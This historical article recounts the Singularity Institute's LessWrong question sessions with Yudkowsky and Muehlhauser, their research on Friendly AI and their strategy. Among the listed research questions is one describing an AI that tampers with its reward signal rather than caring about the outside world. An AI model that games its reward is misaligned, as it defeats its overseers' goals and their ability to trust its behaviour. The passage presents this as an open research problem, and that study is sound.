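# The Singularity Institute's question sessions on LessWrong: Yudkowsky in 2010 and Muehlhauser in 2011

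## How readers' questions were chosen and answered

The Singularity Institute was a small American charity that worked to make smarter-than-human artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People in the discussions described here mostly call it SIAI or SI. Twice, readers of the website LessWrong proposed and voted on questions for one of the institute's leading figures, who chose which ones to answer on video. Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, recorded his answers in December 2009. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, did the same two years later and added written answers in January 2012.

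The institute's work was based on a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Yudkowsky expected that once such a system could improve its own design, it would gain ability very fast, which he and others called an intelligence explosion. Its goals would then largely determine what happened to everyone else. The institute used the term Friendly AI (FAI) for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity. It considered building one whose goals did not to be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future.

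LessWrong was, at least on its face, about how to reason well. It grew out of blog posts Yudkowsky wrote on that subject, many of them for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. LessWrong readers vote comments up or down, and the site can sort a discussion by score. Many readers knew Yudkowsky first as a writer on rationality and second as an AI researcher, which helps explain what they asked him.

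Muehlhauser came to the institute through that readership. He arrived in April 2011 as an unpaid visiting fellow, became a paid researcher at the end of the summer and took over as executive director in November. The Computer History Museum's short biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*, credits him with dozens of articles on technological forecasting, the intelligence explosion and the psychology of rationality.

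### Thirty answers from Yudkowsky

On 29 October 2009, a reader proposed the first session in *A Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer* (MichaelGR, 2009), complaining that Yudkowsky got too little speaking time on BloggingheadsTV, a site that hosted filmed conversations. Yudkowsky would answer readers' questions on camera, starting with the highest-scored and skipping any he chose. He replied, "I'd do it."

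Most commenters liked the idea, but cousin_it stayed out because it felt "too cultish". Yudkowsky answered, "Give me a break." Vladimir_Nesov saw nothing wrong with interviews but thought MichaelGR's admiring tone did sound a bit cultish. AndrewKemendo suggested questioning several people from the site instead of one. MichaelGR had meant parts of the post as a joke, but concluded that a plainer invitation would have been wiser.

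The question thread opened on 11 November. MichaelGR (2009), in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky: Ask Your Questions*, set five rules:

1. Each comment should hold one question, so that a vote for the comment was a vote for that question alone.
2. Questions should be clear and short, a few paragraphs at most.
3. Yudkowsky could ignore any question, even one with 3^^^3 votes (a number, in mathematical shorthand, far too large to write out).
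4. Anyone who referred to something online should link to it.
5. The thread would stay open for at least seven days, after which Yudkowsky would film when it suited him.

MichaelGR also encouraged people to ask about things outside the site's usual topics. On 18 November, when the seven days were up, a note in the post reminded readers to look through the questions and vote. The thread drew over 650 comments, but most were discussion and only dozens were questions.

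Yudkowsky filmed his replies on 11 December 2009 and sent the files on 22 December. MichaelGR (2010) published them on 7 January in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky: Video Answers*. Yudkowsky's remarks about recent progress and his current work therefore refer to December 2009, although people tend to date the answers to January 2010.

The 30 questions fall into five kinds.

| Kind | Number | Which questions | An example |
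|---|---|---|---|
| His life, habits and fiction | 10 | 1–4, 6, 8, 10, 15, 25, 27 | What does a typical workday look like? |
| Rationality | 5 | 13, 16, 19, 28, 30 | How young can children start to train as rationalists? |
| Metaphysics and consciousness | 4 | 14, 20, 24, 29 | How likely is it that we live in the base layer of reality, and not in a simulation? |
| AI research | 5 | 9, 12, 18, 21, 26 | What progress has he made on Friendly AI in the last five years? |
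| Strategy, careers and ethics | 6 | 5, 7, 11, 17, 22, 23 | What should readers do if they want to help save the human race? |

Some of these questions could go in other categories. Question 17, about when someone might build an AGI that is not Friendly, is as much about forecasting research as about strategy. Question 29, about what Yudkowsky would do if any general mind turned out to have to be conscious, bears directly on how to design such a mind. Moving both would raise AI research to seven questions, still under a quarter of the total.

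The clips roughly follow the vote ranking at the time of filming, with the skipped questions taken out. Seven of the first ten concern Yudkowsky himself or his fiction, compared with three of the remaining twenty. The first four are about his information diet, the books he has been reading, his workday and his brain. These personal questions came early because readers had voted them to the top, not because Yudkowsky chose them over weightier ones. The first question on the substance of AI research comes ninth, from a reader who was "still not 100% certain" of the institute's goals and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted a theoretical model of Friendly AI or actual blueprints.

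### The question Yudkowsky skipped

Hanson's question is the clearest case of a popular one that got no video. He asked why most academic experts in neighbouring fields, having considered Yudkowsky's main arguments, did not agree with his main claims. The question now ranks sixth in *Ask Your Questions*. Voting continued after the filming, so it may have ranked somewhat lower in December 2009, but it is unlikely to have ranked below the questions about anime or loneliness, which did get videos.

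Yudkowsky argued about the question with Hanson at length in the comments, which may be why he passed over it on camera. He rejected its premise, saying he knew of no academic apart from Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom who had even tried to consider the arguments. He later remembered two more, Steve Omohundro and Peter Cheeseman. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, also rejected the premise. He thought that most people agreed once they saw the claims worked out precisely, and he attributed much of the remaining disagreement to libertarian dislike of a single controlling system.

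Hanson gave the example of a panel on the long-term future of AI that the field's main American association had recently convened. Its interim report was sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky found conclusions in the report but no arguments. He assumed by default that eminent researchers had made a snap judgment on a subject outside their own work, and would drop that assumption as soon as someone showed him an analysis that broke the problem into parts. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had not made this easy for them, because he had neither written up his key arguments in a compact, standard form and sent them to journals nor asked the panel's members for their reasons. Experts of higher standing were unlikely to come to him, Hanson argued, so the conversation would never happen and each side could go on dismissing the other.

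Hanson seems to have had the better argument here, at least from an outsider's point of view. Even if Yudkowsky was right that the panel had never engaged with his reasoning, an outsider could not have known. In his last request, Hanson asked how the disagreement should look to an intelligent person who could see only its outward features, such as each party's credentials and effort. Yudkowsky did not address this directly in any of the 30 clips. He came closest in his answer to question 22, where a reader asked what he would do next if Omega, the all-knowing being of LessWrong's thought experiments, told him that "Robin" was right. That question was about his plans, so he could answer it without explaining why the experts were unpersuaded.

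### Nine answers from Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser opened his own thread on 7 November 2011, within hours of his appointment. He modelled it on Yudkowsky's session but said in advance that he would favour questions about the institute as an organization. The thread drew 182 comments. One reader asked about Muehlhauser's information diet, in nearly the same words as the question that had opened the 2009 videos. He answered in the comments instead of on video because the question had little to do with the organization. He dealt with a few smaller matters there too. His videos did not answer several pointed questions about how the institute ran itself.

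The video appeared on 10 December. In it lukeprog (2011), in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, to give Muehlhauser his LessWrong username, took nine questions in this order:

1. Are the many recent staff changes a sign of instability? (wedrifid)
2. Will it hurt the institute's standing that its director was so recently an intern? (JoshuaZ)
3. What will he do about the institute's perceived and actual lack of rigour? (quartz)
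4. If someone as able as the mathematician Terence Tao offered to work on Friendly AI for free, what would the institute give him to do? (XiXiDu)
5. What would change with 10 or 100 million dollars? (XiXiDu)
6. Should the institute work only on AI, or on rationality as well? (JoshuaZ)
7. What events would make it rethink its basic purpose? (JoshuaZ)
8. Would it do experimental AI research? (XiXiDu)
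9. Does it plan more research on ways to a good outcome other than building a Friendly AI itself? (Wei_Dai)

Five people asked the nine questions, and two of them asked six between them. That is a small group, although other readers' votes helped move those questions up. The questions are still clearly less personal than those put to Yudkowsky in 2009. Only the second asks about Muehlhauser's own history, and it does so for the institute's sake. Some of the difference must come from Muehlhauser's stated preference, and some from readers' curiosity about Yudkowsky, whose writing they had known for years.

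Muehlhauser answered weeks after the questions came in, so he had time to write back and ask what quartz meant by rigour. In the video, he responds first to his original reading, that quartz was asking about publishing in academic journals, and then to quartz's clarification that they wanted to see a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years.

### Video or text

Readers began debating video versus text before Yudkowsky recorded his answers. In the comments on MichaelGR's proposal, Richard_Kennaway objected that text is faster and lets readers skip around. Gwern, who is hearing-impaired, found the Bloggingheads interviews nearly impossible to follow. But Wilka liked having recordings for the commute to work, and John_Maxwell had a better attention span for lectures than for text. MichaelGR thought there was something special about seeing and hearing a teacher. LucasSloan supported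 video and offered to transcribe it if necessary.

MichaelGR posted the video answers in January 2010 as 30 separate clips, without a transcript. Each clip appeared under a link to its question but without the question's text. The fifth was on a different site from the rest because YouTube did not accept videos longer than ten minutes. On *Video Answers*, one commenter typed out the questions, and another gathered all the clips except the fifth into a playlist. A third asked why the answers had to be on video and was told that people absorb video more naturally, even if it takes them longer.

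The complaint came up again in August 2011, when the reader ArisKatsaris called Yudkowsky's session the most horribly designed thing they had ever seen. A visitor might have to open 30 links to find the answer to a particular question, and anyone listening while doing something else had to come back every few minutes to start the next clip. ArisKatsaris gave up after about the third clip. When Muehlhauser announced that he too would answer on video, ArisKatsaris begged him to use text, or at least to supply a single audio file and print the questions on the same page. Another reader, who understood written English better than spoken, added that text could be read in short breaks at work and did not need a fast connection.

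Curiousepic, who eventually transcribed Yudkowsky's answers, had defended the use of video, arguing that it holds something text lacks and that it is easy to get text from video but not the reverse. Curiousepic then volunteered to do the transcription, estimating that two hours of speech at 150 words a minute would take six hours to type, and doubled that to twelve for safety, spread over 24 days. Curiousepic finished the transcript, about 16,000 words long, within a week, on 14 November 2011. It has a score of 112 points on LessWrong, against 49 for the post with the videos, though the comparison is rough because the posts are nearly two years apart. One grateful reader who hated watching video said that they would otherwise never have learned what was in the answers.

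Muehlhauser also answered on video, but he addressed most of the objections. He recorded one continuous video and put an audio file and a full transcript on the same page, with headings and each question written out. At the end he remarked that this took more work than people might think, and that he might do it again, "maybe without the video, maybe with the video". He soon called for a second round of questions, which he answered in text alone in January 2012.

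## What the institute said about its research

Yudkowsky said that the institute wanted an actual blueprint for a Friendly AI, not just a theory of one. The reader who asked had offered as the alternative AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. Yudkowsky expected to need such theories along the way, because they spell out what a working design is supposed to do. He would start with a precise but impractical AI and then make it practical. He thought starting with an imprecise one would produce some observations, but doubted anyone would know what they meant.

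Yudkowsky explained this better in June 2013, when he announced a technical draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Someone who can describe a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power is still a long way from building Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, but anyone who can't describe even that machine is confused about chess and has no hope of building one with limited computing power. He admitted he could not be certain that self-modifying AI was like chess in this respect.

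Another reader asked whether rougher approaches had any future. Yudkowsky thought they might produce data that a theorist could use, and that they were probably not very dangerous while AI was weak. But plenty of people were already doing that work, and he would not spend the institute's money on more of it. He wanted mathematics that suddenly made the structure of intelligence clearer. His usual example was Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another. He said most papers full of Greek symbols did not provide that kind of clarity.

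### A billion self-modifications

Yudkowsky wanted precision because a self-improving AI might rewrite itself a billion times in a row and would have to survive every rewrite. He gave no failure rates, so the ones here are illustrative. If each rewrite independently has a chance p of ruining the AI, its chance of surviving n rewrites is (1 − p)^n. Over a billion rewrites, that is about 37% if p is one in a billion, and about 1 in 10^434 if p is one in a million. For a 99% chance of survival, p must be about one in a hundred billion.

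Ordinary testing cannot show that a failure rate is that low. A million trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued on similar grounds that statistical tests do not suit changes that could be catastrophic, and that something like mathematical proof might. If an AI proves from its axioms that each change is safe, the risk is that the axioms are false, and that risk does not recur with each change.

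The calculation assumes that p stays the same. If the AI got better at checking its own changes, p would fall, and if it fell fast enough, the total risk could stay small over any number of steps. Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, worried in the 2011 question thread that someone would prove a design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in the definition of "safe". He wrote that cryptographers were still making such mistakes after decades of practice, and that he expected Friendly AI to be harder.

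Yudkowsky did not ask for certainty about everything. He was willing to have no idea how long a program would take to find a proof, as long as he knew that anything it presented as a proof was valid.

### What Yudkowsky could report in 2009

Yudkowsky worked on Friendly AI with Marcello Herreshoff, his main collaborator. They sat down with notebooks, and one proposed ideas while the other looked for flaws. After two or three hours they had lunch, then did the same again. Yudkowsky took the next day off because he had found that he could not work on the problem productively two days in a row. He kept this schedule of four to six hours every other day only during periods he set aside for the research. In December 2009 he was instead organizing his earlier posts into a book on rationality.

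When asked what progress he had made in five years, Yudkowsky named a better grasp of probability theory, a clearer view of what the problems were, and Timeless Decision Theory. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the computation that produces its decision, so it expects any exact copy of itself to decide the same way. Two copies would therefore cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The institute published a paper on the theory in late 2010.

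Yudkowsky said he had spent one season of the past year working with Herreshoff. They had suspected a problem, which he did not name, and could now state formally what they wanted to do and why the obvious approach failed. They had also found a workaround, which he called a hack because it lacked properties that a real solution should have. He counted this as some progress on understanding the problem but none on solving it. He said he would rather not talk about most of the other progress.

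He said that Wei Dai had made the most interesting progress on Friendly AI of anyone outside the institute. He could not think of any published work labelled AGI that did not fail immediately. He put this down partly to selection, since a sensible academic who had solved a piece of the problem would call it plain AI because the AGI label damaged reputations. He admired much of plain AI, including Pearl's work and the Bayesian methods used in robotics.

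### The unnamed problem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft may be about the same problem. It concerns an AI building a smarter successor with the same goals. Suppose the AI acts only on what it can prove, and its successor reasons from the same axioms. Because the successor is smarter, the AI cannot work out all of the successor's actions in advance, so it has to know in general that whatever the successor proves is true.

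Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents an AI that reasons consistently from giving general approval to its successor's reasoning, or even its own. Suppose a set of axioms can prove "if these axioms prove statement C, then C is true". According to the theorem, the axioms can then prove C itself. Axioms that could prove this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

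In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a LessWrong post from 2012, a reader called Benja presented the difficulty as a game. The player accepts or rejects a computer program, and an accepted program then makes the next choice. The worst choice is to self-destruct, so a player should accept only programs that will never do so and will never accept one that might. Benja imagined a series of logical systems, each able to show that the one below can be trusted. A program that reasons at level seven can accept one at level six, which can accept one at level five, and so on down to level zero, where a program can't accept another.

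One way around this is to let a program recognize copies of itself as a special case. Yudkowsky replied that he and Herreshoff had considered such tricks, and that all of them treated "modify self" differently from other actions. An AI using such a trick could trust a copy it made by rewriting itself, but not an identical copy built from transistors.

In 2013 the two men reported technical ways to avoid the obstacle for agents that rely on proofs, but they had no general solution for agents that reason with probabilities, as any real AI would have to. This fits the 2009 description well, since the same two people again found that the straightforward approach failed and had only a partial way around it. But neither Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement nor the 2012 discussion traces the problem to the 2009 work, so the match is likely but not certain.

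### The argument over rigour

By 2011 some readers wanted more information about the institute's research. The reader quartz, whose question came third in Muehlhauser's video, wrote that "essentially no academics" believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had recently said in a talk that most of what one needs to know to build a Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI in general. If so, quartz argued, AI and machine-learning researchers should be able to appreciate the institute's work, but they did not. The reader also thought the institute's publications, including Timeless Decision Theory, were mostly high-level arguments.

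James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he was an academic and did believe it. When someone asked which research he had seen, he said he was writing a book about the Singularity, had read most of Yudkowsky's writings and thought very highly of them.

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, named more people who valued its work. He said the philosopher David Chalmers had called its decision theory a major advance, but was frustrated that the institute had not done more to bring it to academic philosophers. Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro were among those who had found the institute's work helpful in their own. Shulman conceded that these people were a minority and that the institute was not well integrated with academia. Most of them were also philosophers or economists, and quartz had asked about AI researchers, so only Omohundro, a computer scientist, really counts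 against the complaint.

Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, said that the shortage of journal articles had been his own biggest concern when he first got involved. In March 2011 he had given four reasons to publish in mainstream journals. Some donors would take the institute more seriously, and it would look more credible in general. Its staff would spend less time answering the same questions, and researchers elsewhere would find it easier to understand the problems and help solve them.

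He changed his mind after moving to the Bay Area in April, for four reasons. More people read Yudkowsky's blog posts and Bostrom's preprints than read the journals. Writers spent much of their time on revisions after a journal had accepted the article, when the important ideas were already on paper. Reviewers were biased against anything that sounded weird. Publication took between four months and two years, too slow for people trying to solve urgent problems. He still wanted the institute to publish more, but mostly as blog posts and working papers.

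Muehlhauser's model was the Polymath Project, which the mathematician Tim Gowers started in January 2009 by posting an unsolved problem on his blog and inviting anyone to help. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved both his problem and a harder one. Muehlhauser said that much the same had happened, more slowly, when Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory on LessWrong. The example supports working in the open better than it supports avoiding journals, because the Polymath group spent months cleaning up its proof and published it in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2012.

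Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers only needed someone to write them, because "the conceptual work has been done". The reader bryjnar asked where the solutions were if the institute was so focused on the most important problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy. bryjnar saw Timeless Decision Theory as a step in the right direction, but thought that the draft needed tightening and that submitting it to a journal would help. Without more work of that kind, bryjnar thought, outsiders might reasonably conclude that the lack of rigour was real.

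"I couldn't agree more," Muehlhauser replied. He said he talked almost non-stop inside the institute about the need to publish, and he listed four papers he was writing alone or with others. Only one, on open problems in Friendly AI, could count as significant research progress. The rest would summarize the basics so that other people could build on them.

This answer was better than the one in the video, but it did not justify the claim about the 30 to 40 papers. In mathematics, people often find out whether an idea works only by writing it down. Benja's 2012 post now opens with a note that there is a problem with the proof, and credits the reader who helped to fix it. This is a good reason to post work online, as Muehlhauser recommended, and also a reason not to count a paper as nearly done before it is written.

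### Problems for Terence Tao

XiXiDu had asked what the institute would give a mathematician like Terence Tao to do. Muehlhauser read out five questions from an interview he had given in September 2011, which MIRI keeps on its website:

1. How can an agent make the best decisions when it can edit its own source code, including the part that makes the decisions? Standard decision theories do not cover such an agent.
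2. How can an AI keep the same utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes, when its ideas about what the world is made of change? An AI meant to care about people might start to describe the world as atoms, and would then have to work out which atoms are people.
3. How can an AI have preferences about the outside world and not about its reward signal? If it cares only about the signal, it may do best by tampering with it.
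4. How can Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs up every program that could have produced the data, use richer kinds of logic? It would also have to allow for the fact that observers see only what is compatible with their existing.
5. How can anyone approximate these ideal methods well enough to run them on a real computer?

These are real research questions, and the first is close to the subject of the 2013 draft. But Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had not yet explained them in full technical detail because it lacked researchers and money. He could only refer Tao to a talk by Yudkowsky. In the interview he had also listed questions about human values, such as how the brain encodes them and whether different people's values would converge if they knew more, but he left those out of the video.

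XiXiDu also asked whether the institute would do experimental AI research. Muehlhauser said experiments would be a diversion at that point, but the institute would run or fund them if they became more important than the theory and it had the money. His concern was priorities, whereas Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone would learn much from experiments without a theory.

In the interview, Muehlhauser said that a safe AI would need a decision mechanism that people could examine mathematically, so it would probably use decision theory and not "a relatively opaque neural nets mechanism". He was describing which kind of AI would be safe, not predicting what companies would build, so the institute was preparing for a kind of system that others might never make.

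### What the institute published later

Most of the promised summaries appeared. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which Muehlhauser wrote with his colleague Anna Salamon, came out in a 2012 book, *Singularity Hypotheses*. His paper on machine ethics came out in the same book under a slightly different title. A third paper, on how to do useful research, does not seem to have come out under the title he gave. The paper on open problems became a series, and the 2013 draft was the second in it. One reader commented that the institute had seemed to be stalling a year earlier, and was impressed that it was "finally publishing technical research".

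More mathematics followed, and two of the institute's researchers, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, cite several of the results in *Embedded Agency* (2019), their overview of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. One is a 2015 conference paper on agents that reason about each other, whose first author, Benya Fallenstein, was the Benja of the 2012 post. Another is *Logical Induction* (2016), a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Muehlhauser had named this problem as one of the fundamental ones remaining in decision theory. Work like this goes a good way towards answering bryjnar, but most of it was new, so it does little to confirm that dozens of papers were ready to write up in 2011.

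quartz's 15 years ran out in late 2026, and no textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI seems to have appeared. There is probably not enough settled mathematics to fill one. The logician Nik Weaver took up the successor problem within months of the draft, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two new logics to avoid the obstacle.

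In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write that the proof-based approach met "serious obstacles". They turn to agents that maximize expected utility, which weigh how good each outcome is by how likely it is. They sketch some basic results for these agents, using versions of a decision theory that Wei Dai introduced. Demski was working outside the institute by then. He had announced in a LessWrong post in August 2024 that he was leaving and looking for funding.

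### Experiments after all

Critics doubted early on that the theory would apply to real AI. In the comments on the 2013 draft, one reader argued that AI could take so many forms that work on any single model was very unlikely to matter, and that it would be better to wait until people knew what AGI would look like. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start somewhere, and that a precise statement of what a model cannot do is already progress.

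Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, raised more specific objections in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He argued that AI had recently succeeded because researchers had moved from logic to statistical learning. He also argued that an agent that proves things about its surroundings must start from assumed probabilities, so its proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Yudkowsky's partial answer to the second point was that an AI's early rewrites would take place inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the world outside. His answer to the first was weaker, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, the opaque kind that Muehlhauser had hoped to avoid.

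Much alignment research now consists of training, testing and examining such networks. Even research on self-improvement, the subject on which Yudkowsky most wanted proofs, has become partly experimental. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still cites the 2013 draft, alongside work on language models that provide their own training rewards and programs that improve their own code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites it alongside a benchmark of real software problems and two versions of a system meant to automate scientific research.

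The change is clearest in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that the first of these papers cites. It is named after the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. The newer system rewrites itself first and then tests the result on programming tasks. Such tests cannot establish a failure rate of one in a hundred billion, but researchers can run them on the systems they have.

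## What the institute said about strategy

Yudkowsky wanted a precise theory so that a very small group could build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an AI carelessly. His answers to questions 5, 7, 9 and 11 contain most of this plan, though he never set it all out in one place. In his metaphor, humanity's survival would depend on "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement", and all other work mattered only as support for them.

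Yudkowsky thought that building AGI depended on understanding the problem, and he wanted to keep that understanding from spreading. Many people assumed that AGI would take a country's worth of computing power or a new Manhattan Project, which he attributed to their not understanding the problem. He expected that once enough people did understand it, one of them would build a simpler AI, to much lower standards, that destroyed the world. So he thought the people who understood had to be few enough that none of them would defect, and that they had to build the AI themselves.

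He gave no numbers, but if each member independently had a 1% chance of defecting, a group of nine would contain a defector about 9% of the time and a group of 100 about 63% of the time. On his assumptions a small group is clearly better, but a group of nine is still risky if one defector is enough.

Yudkowsky arrived at this picture by supposing that the world had been saved and asking what had probably happened beforehand. This method can identify the best of several bad routes, but it does not show that the best one is likely to work.

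In 2009 the group still had far fewer than nine members. A reader asked Yudkowsky what would happen to the research if a meteorite killed him. He said that Herreshoff could not yet replace him but was young and might develop into the lead. Herreshoff's job would be to recognize another Yudkowsky if one turned up. Vassar, the institute's president, would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Yudkowsky said he knew of nobody else who could take over the research, and that if he did, they would already be working together.

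### Do what you are best at and give the money

Yudkowsky told readers who wanted to help to find whatever they were best at. He said that people whose best skill was inventing new mathematics for AI should work for the institute, while those better at investment banking should work on Wall Street and give the institute as much as they could bring themselves to. The institute had some modestly paid work for people in between, who knew the issues and could write papers at a reasonable pace. It also offered interns room and board for about a month to see how they did.

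The case for giving money instead of labour is the economist's argument from comparative advantage. A banker's hourly pay may cover many hours of a researcher's work, so a banker who donates an hour's pay can buy more research than they could do in that hour. Yudkowsky thought people resisted this because money felt like a lesser gift than labour. He cited experiments in which people became less cooperative once someone offered them a dollar, because payment made them think of the exchange as a market transaction instead of a favour.

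Yudkowsky did not ask donors to live on as little as possible. He gave the example of someone who earned $500,000 a year, kept $50,000 and gave away $450,000. He thought it would probably be better to keep $100,000 and give $400,000, because more people would be willing to follow. Nine donors giving $400,000 contribute as much as eight giving $450,000. He admitted that no actual donor on Wall Street came close to either figure.

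The argument also depends on the institute being able to turn money into progress. Yudkowsky said it should be able to, now that Vassar was running it. But he also thought that if Friendly AI became fashionable and attracted billions of dollars, the money would do harm, because prestigious people would drown out the sane ones with noise. His case for giving therefore applied to the next few donations to one organization, and a donor had to trust his judgment of that organization.

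Some readers doubted that so few people could do the work. In the 2009 question thread, someone from the institute wrote that almost no one could do Friendly AI research or even recognize the talent for it, but that perhaps 60% of Americans could donate without seriously affecting their way of life. Another commenter answered that a good mathematician who understood the problem could contribute as well as anyone, because there was not yet a field to master. That seems right about 2009, since two people with notebooks had not built up a body of knowledge that would take a newcomer years to learn.

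In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered whether the institute deserved donations. He quoted Muehlhauser's response to a draft, which was that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the organization's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted the admission in the institute's favour. The admission also suggests that Yudkowsky had been too confident in 2009 about what the institute could do with more money.

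### "Crunch time"

The $500,000 example came up because a reader, who mentioned string theory and Beethoven as alternatives, had asked whether the only legitimate occupations for an intelligent person were now working on the Singularity and making money to fund it. Yudkowsky essentially said yes, and asked why the question should be limited to intelligent people.

"This is crunch time for the entire human species," Yudkowsky said, comparing it to the hour before a final exam. He said an intergalactic civilization might depend on what people did now, and he did not think anyone could justify giving up part of it for something enjoyable today. He imagined a 15-year-old, some years after a good outcome, asking an adult what they had been doing at the decisive moment. The adult answers that they were making art to inspire people to fight global warming, which the 15-year-old has never heard of.

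Yudkowsky conceded that hardly anyone could live this way, and that he couldn't either. He said he held doors open for old ladies because he stopped working properly if he was an altruist only in theory. He denied that civilization needed more art and less work on the Singularity than it already had, but he did not call art worthless.

In the comments on *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, one reader agreed about string theory, since a self-improving AI would solve its problems faster than a few more clever physicists could. The same reader then asked whether people shouldn't also do other work that reduced existential risk, since the institute was not certain to succeed. Another reader thought the world needed tuberculosis drugs more urgently than Friendly AI research, and that the future would take care of itself. Someone replied that it might not, and that this was the reason to worry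 about existential risk.

In a third objection, a commenter wrote that society is a mass of activities that support each other, often without anyone intending it. Computer gamers, for example, had helped pay for faster chips, and Yudkowsky was planning his book with FreeMind, free software that nobody had written for the Singularity Institute's sake. The commenter argued that the institute relied on by-products of this economy and might do better to work out how to get more of them.

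Thinking at the margin partly answers this, because one gamer more or less does not change the price of chips. But it does not help anyone predict which work will matter, and the person writing FreeMind could not have known that theirs would. Yudkowsky's advice is most persuasive for people who already know they would otherwise do something of little use.

One reader worried about how talk of intergalactic civilization would sound to ordinary voters. Yudkowsky replied that people who wanted to quote him out of context already had plenty of material, and added, "I say screw it." Another commenter worried more about intelligent people in high positions, who might use such quotations to avoid rethinking their priorities.

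### When AGI might arrive

In question 17, a reader asked for an estimate, with confidence intervals, of when someone might build an AGI that was not Friendly. "I have no idea," Yudkowsky said. He thought that making up probabilities would not even convey what he did know.

He did say that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it had not arrived already, would keep growing, but that a graph of the probability of each arrival year would rise and then fall, because AGI would probably have arrived before the later years. For example, if the chance is 1% in the first year and goes up by one percentage point each year that AGI has not arrived, the most likely arrival year is the tenth, at about 6%, even though the yearly chance is still rising.

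He also said he was not acting as if he expected to die tomorrow, nor as if people could "safely take until 2050". He said this was not a probability estimate, but it gives a rough idea of how urgent he thought the problem was.

On the second half of the question, about who would build AGI, Yudkowsky first named academic researchers, then corrected himself and ranked commercial developers first, academia second and the military third. His commercial developers included start-ups, hedge funds and companies improving their own AI, and he counted Google among them. He thought ordinary industry was unlikely to build AGI, and that AGI was even less likely to evolve by accident, because people trying to build it would succeed first.

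Muehlhauser was more forthcoming about dates in January 2012, though he too avoided an official forecast. He gave the results of a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom at an Oxford conference a year earlier, and separate estimates from five unnamed members of his staff. *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011) reports the survey's median estimates as a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Participants thought industry, academia and the military or government were most likely to create it. Only 35 people answered, and their dates for a 50% chance ranged from 2030 to 3050.

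A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had similar results. The combined forecast of AI researchers questioned in 2023 was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could match people at every task. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. By either survey, Yudkowsky was reasonable not to count on having until 2050, and the 13-year shift somewhat supports his distrust of precise dates.

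### Why Yudkowsky would not lie for the cause

Yudkowsky had once said that even if he knew of an argument that could make anyone support the institute, a sort of "mind hack", he would not use it. Question 23 was why he wouldn't, if the aim was to save the world.

Yudkowsky's main reason for being honest with supporters was that he had already been wrong once. When he began, he wanted to build any AI as fast as possible, because he had not realized that making it Friendly would be a problem. Since he had been honest about his reasons, he could explain his mistake to his supporters. If he had told them that AI was bound to be safe and would cure cancer, explaining why they should now stop and do mathematics would have been much harder.

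Honesty had also helped Yudkowsky find the mistake. At first he saw the need to make AI Friendly as a minor possibility. He pursued it because he felt he owed it to Brian Atkins, an early funder, who might have preferred to support someone more careful.

Yudkowsky guessed that teams that tried to behave ethically would reach good outcomes more often than teams that abandoned their ethics. The best counterexample he could think of was Knut Haukelid, the Norwegian saboteur who sank a civilian ferry to keep heavy water from the Nazi nuclear programme, but he did not find one case persuasive enough. He also conceded that his own history was weak evidence because he had not tried both approaches. The argument about mistakes is stronger than the guess about teams, because anyone whose plans may change needs supporters who can still believe them when they explain the new plan.

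### Muehlhauser's plans for the organization

By December 2011 the arrangements Yudkowsky had described were changing. Answering as lukeprog, Muehlhauser said that Vassar was starting a personalized medicine company. Vassar would keep the title of president and continue making contacts for the institute, but without a salary. Jasen Murray, who ran the visiting fellows programme, had left for a business opportunity. Louie Helm had become director of development and Carl Shulman had joined as a researcher, both after volunteering for a long time.

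Muehlhauser did not think this was a sign of instability, or worry that he had gone from first contact to executive director within nine months. He said the institute put people where they could do the most good, however long they had been there. But his promotion left the research team with one fewer member. Yudkowsky had relied on two men to run things or recognize talent in an emergency. Two were scarcely enough for an organization, and one of them now had another job.

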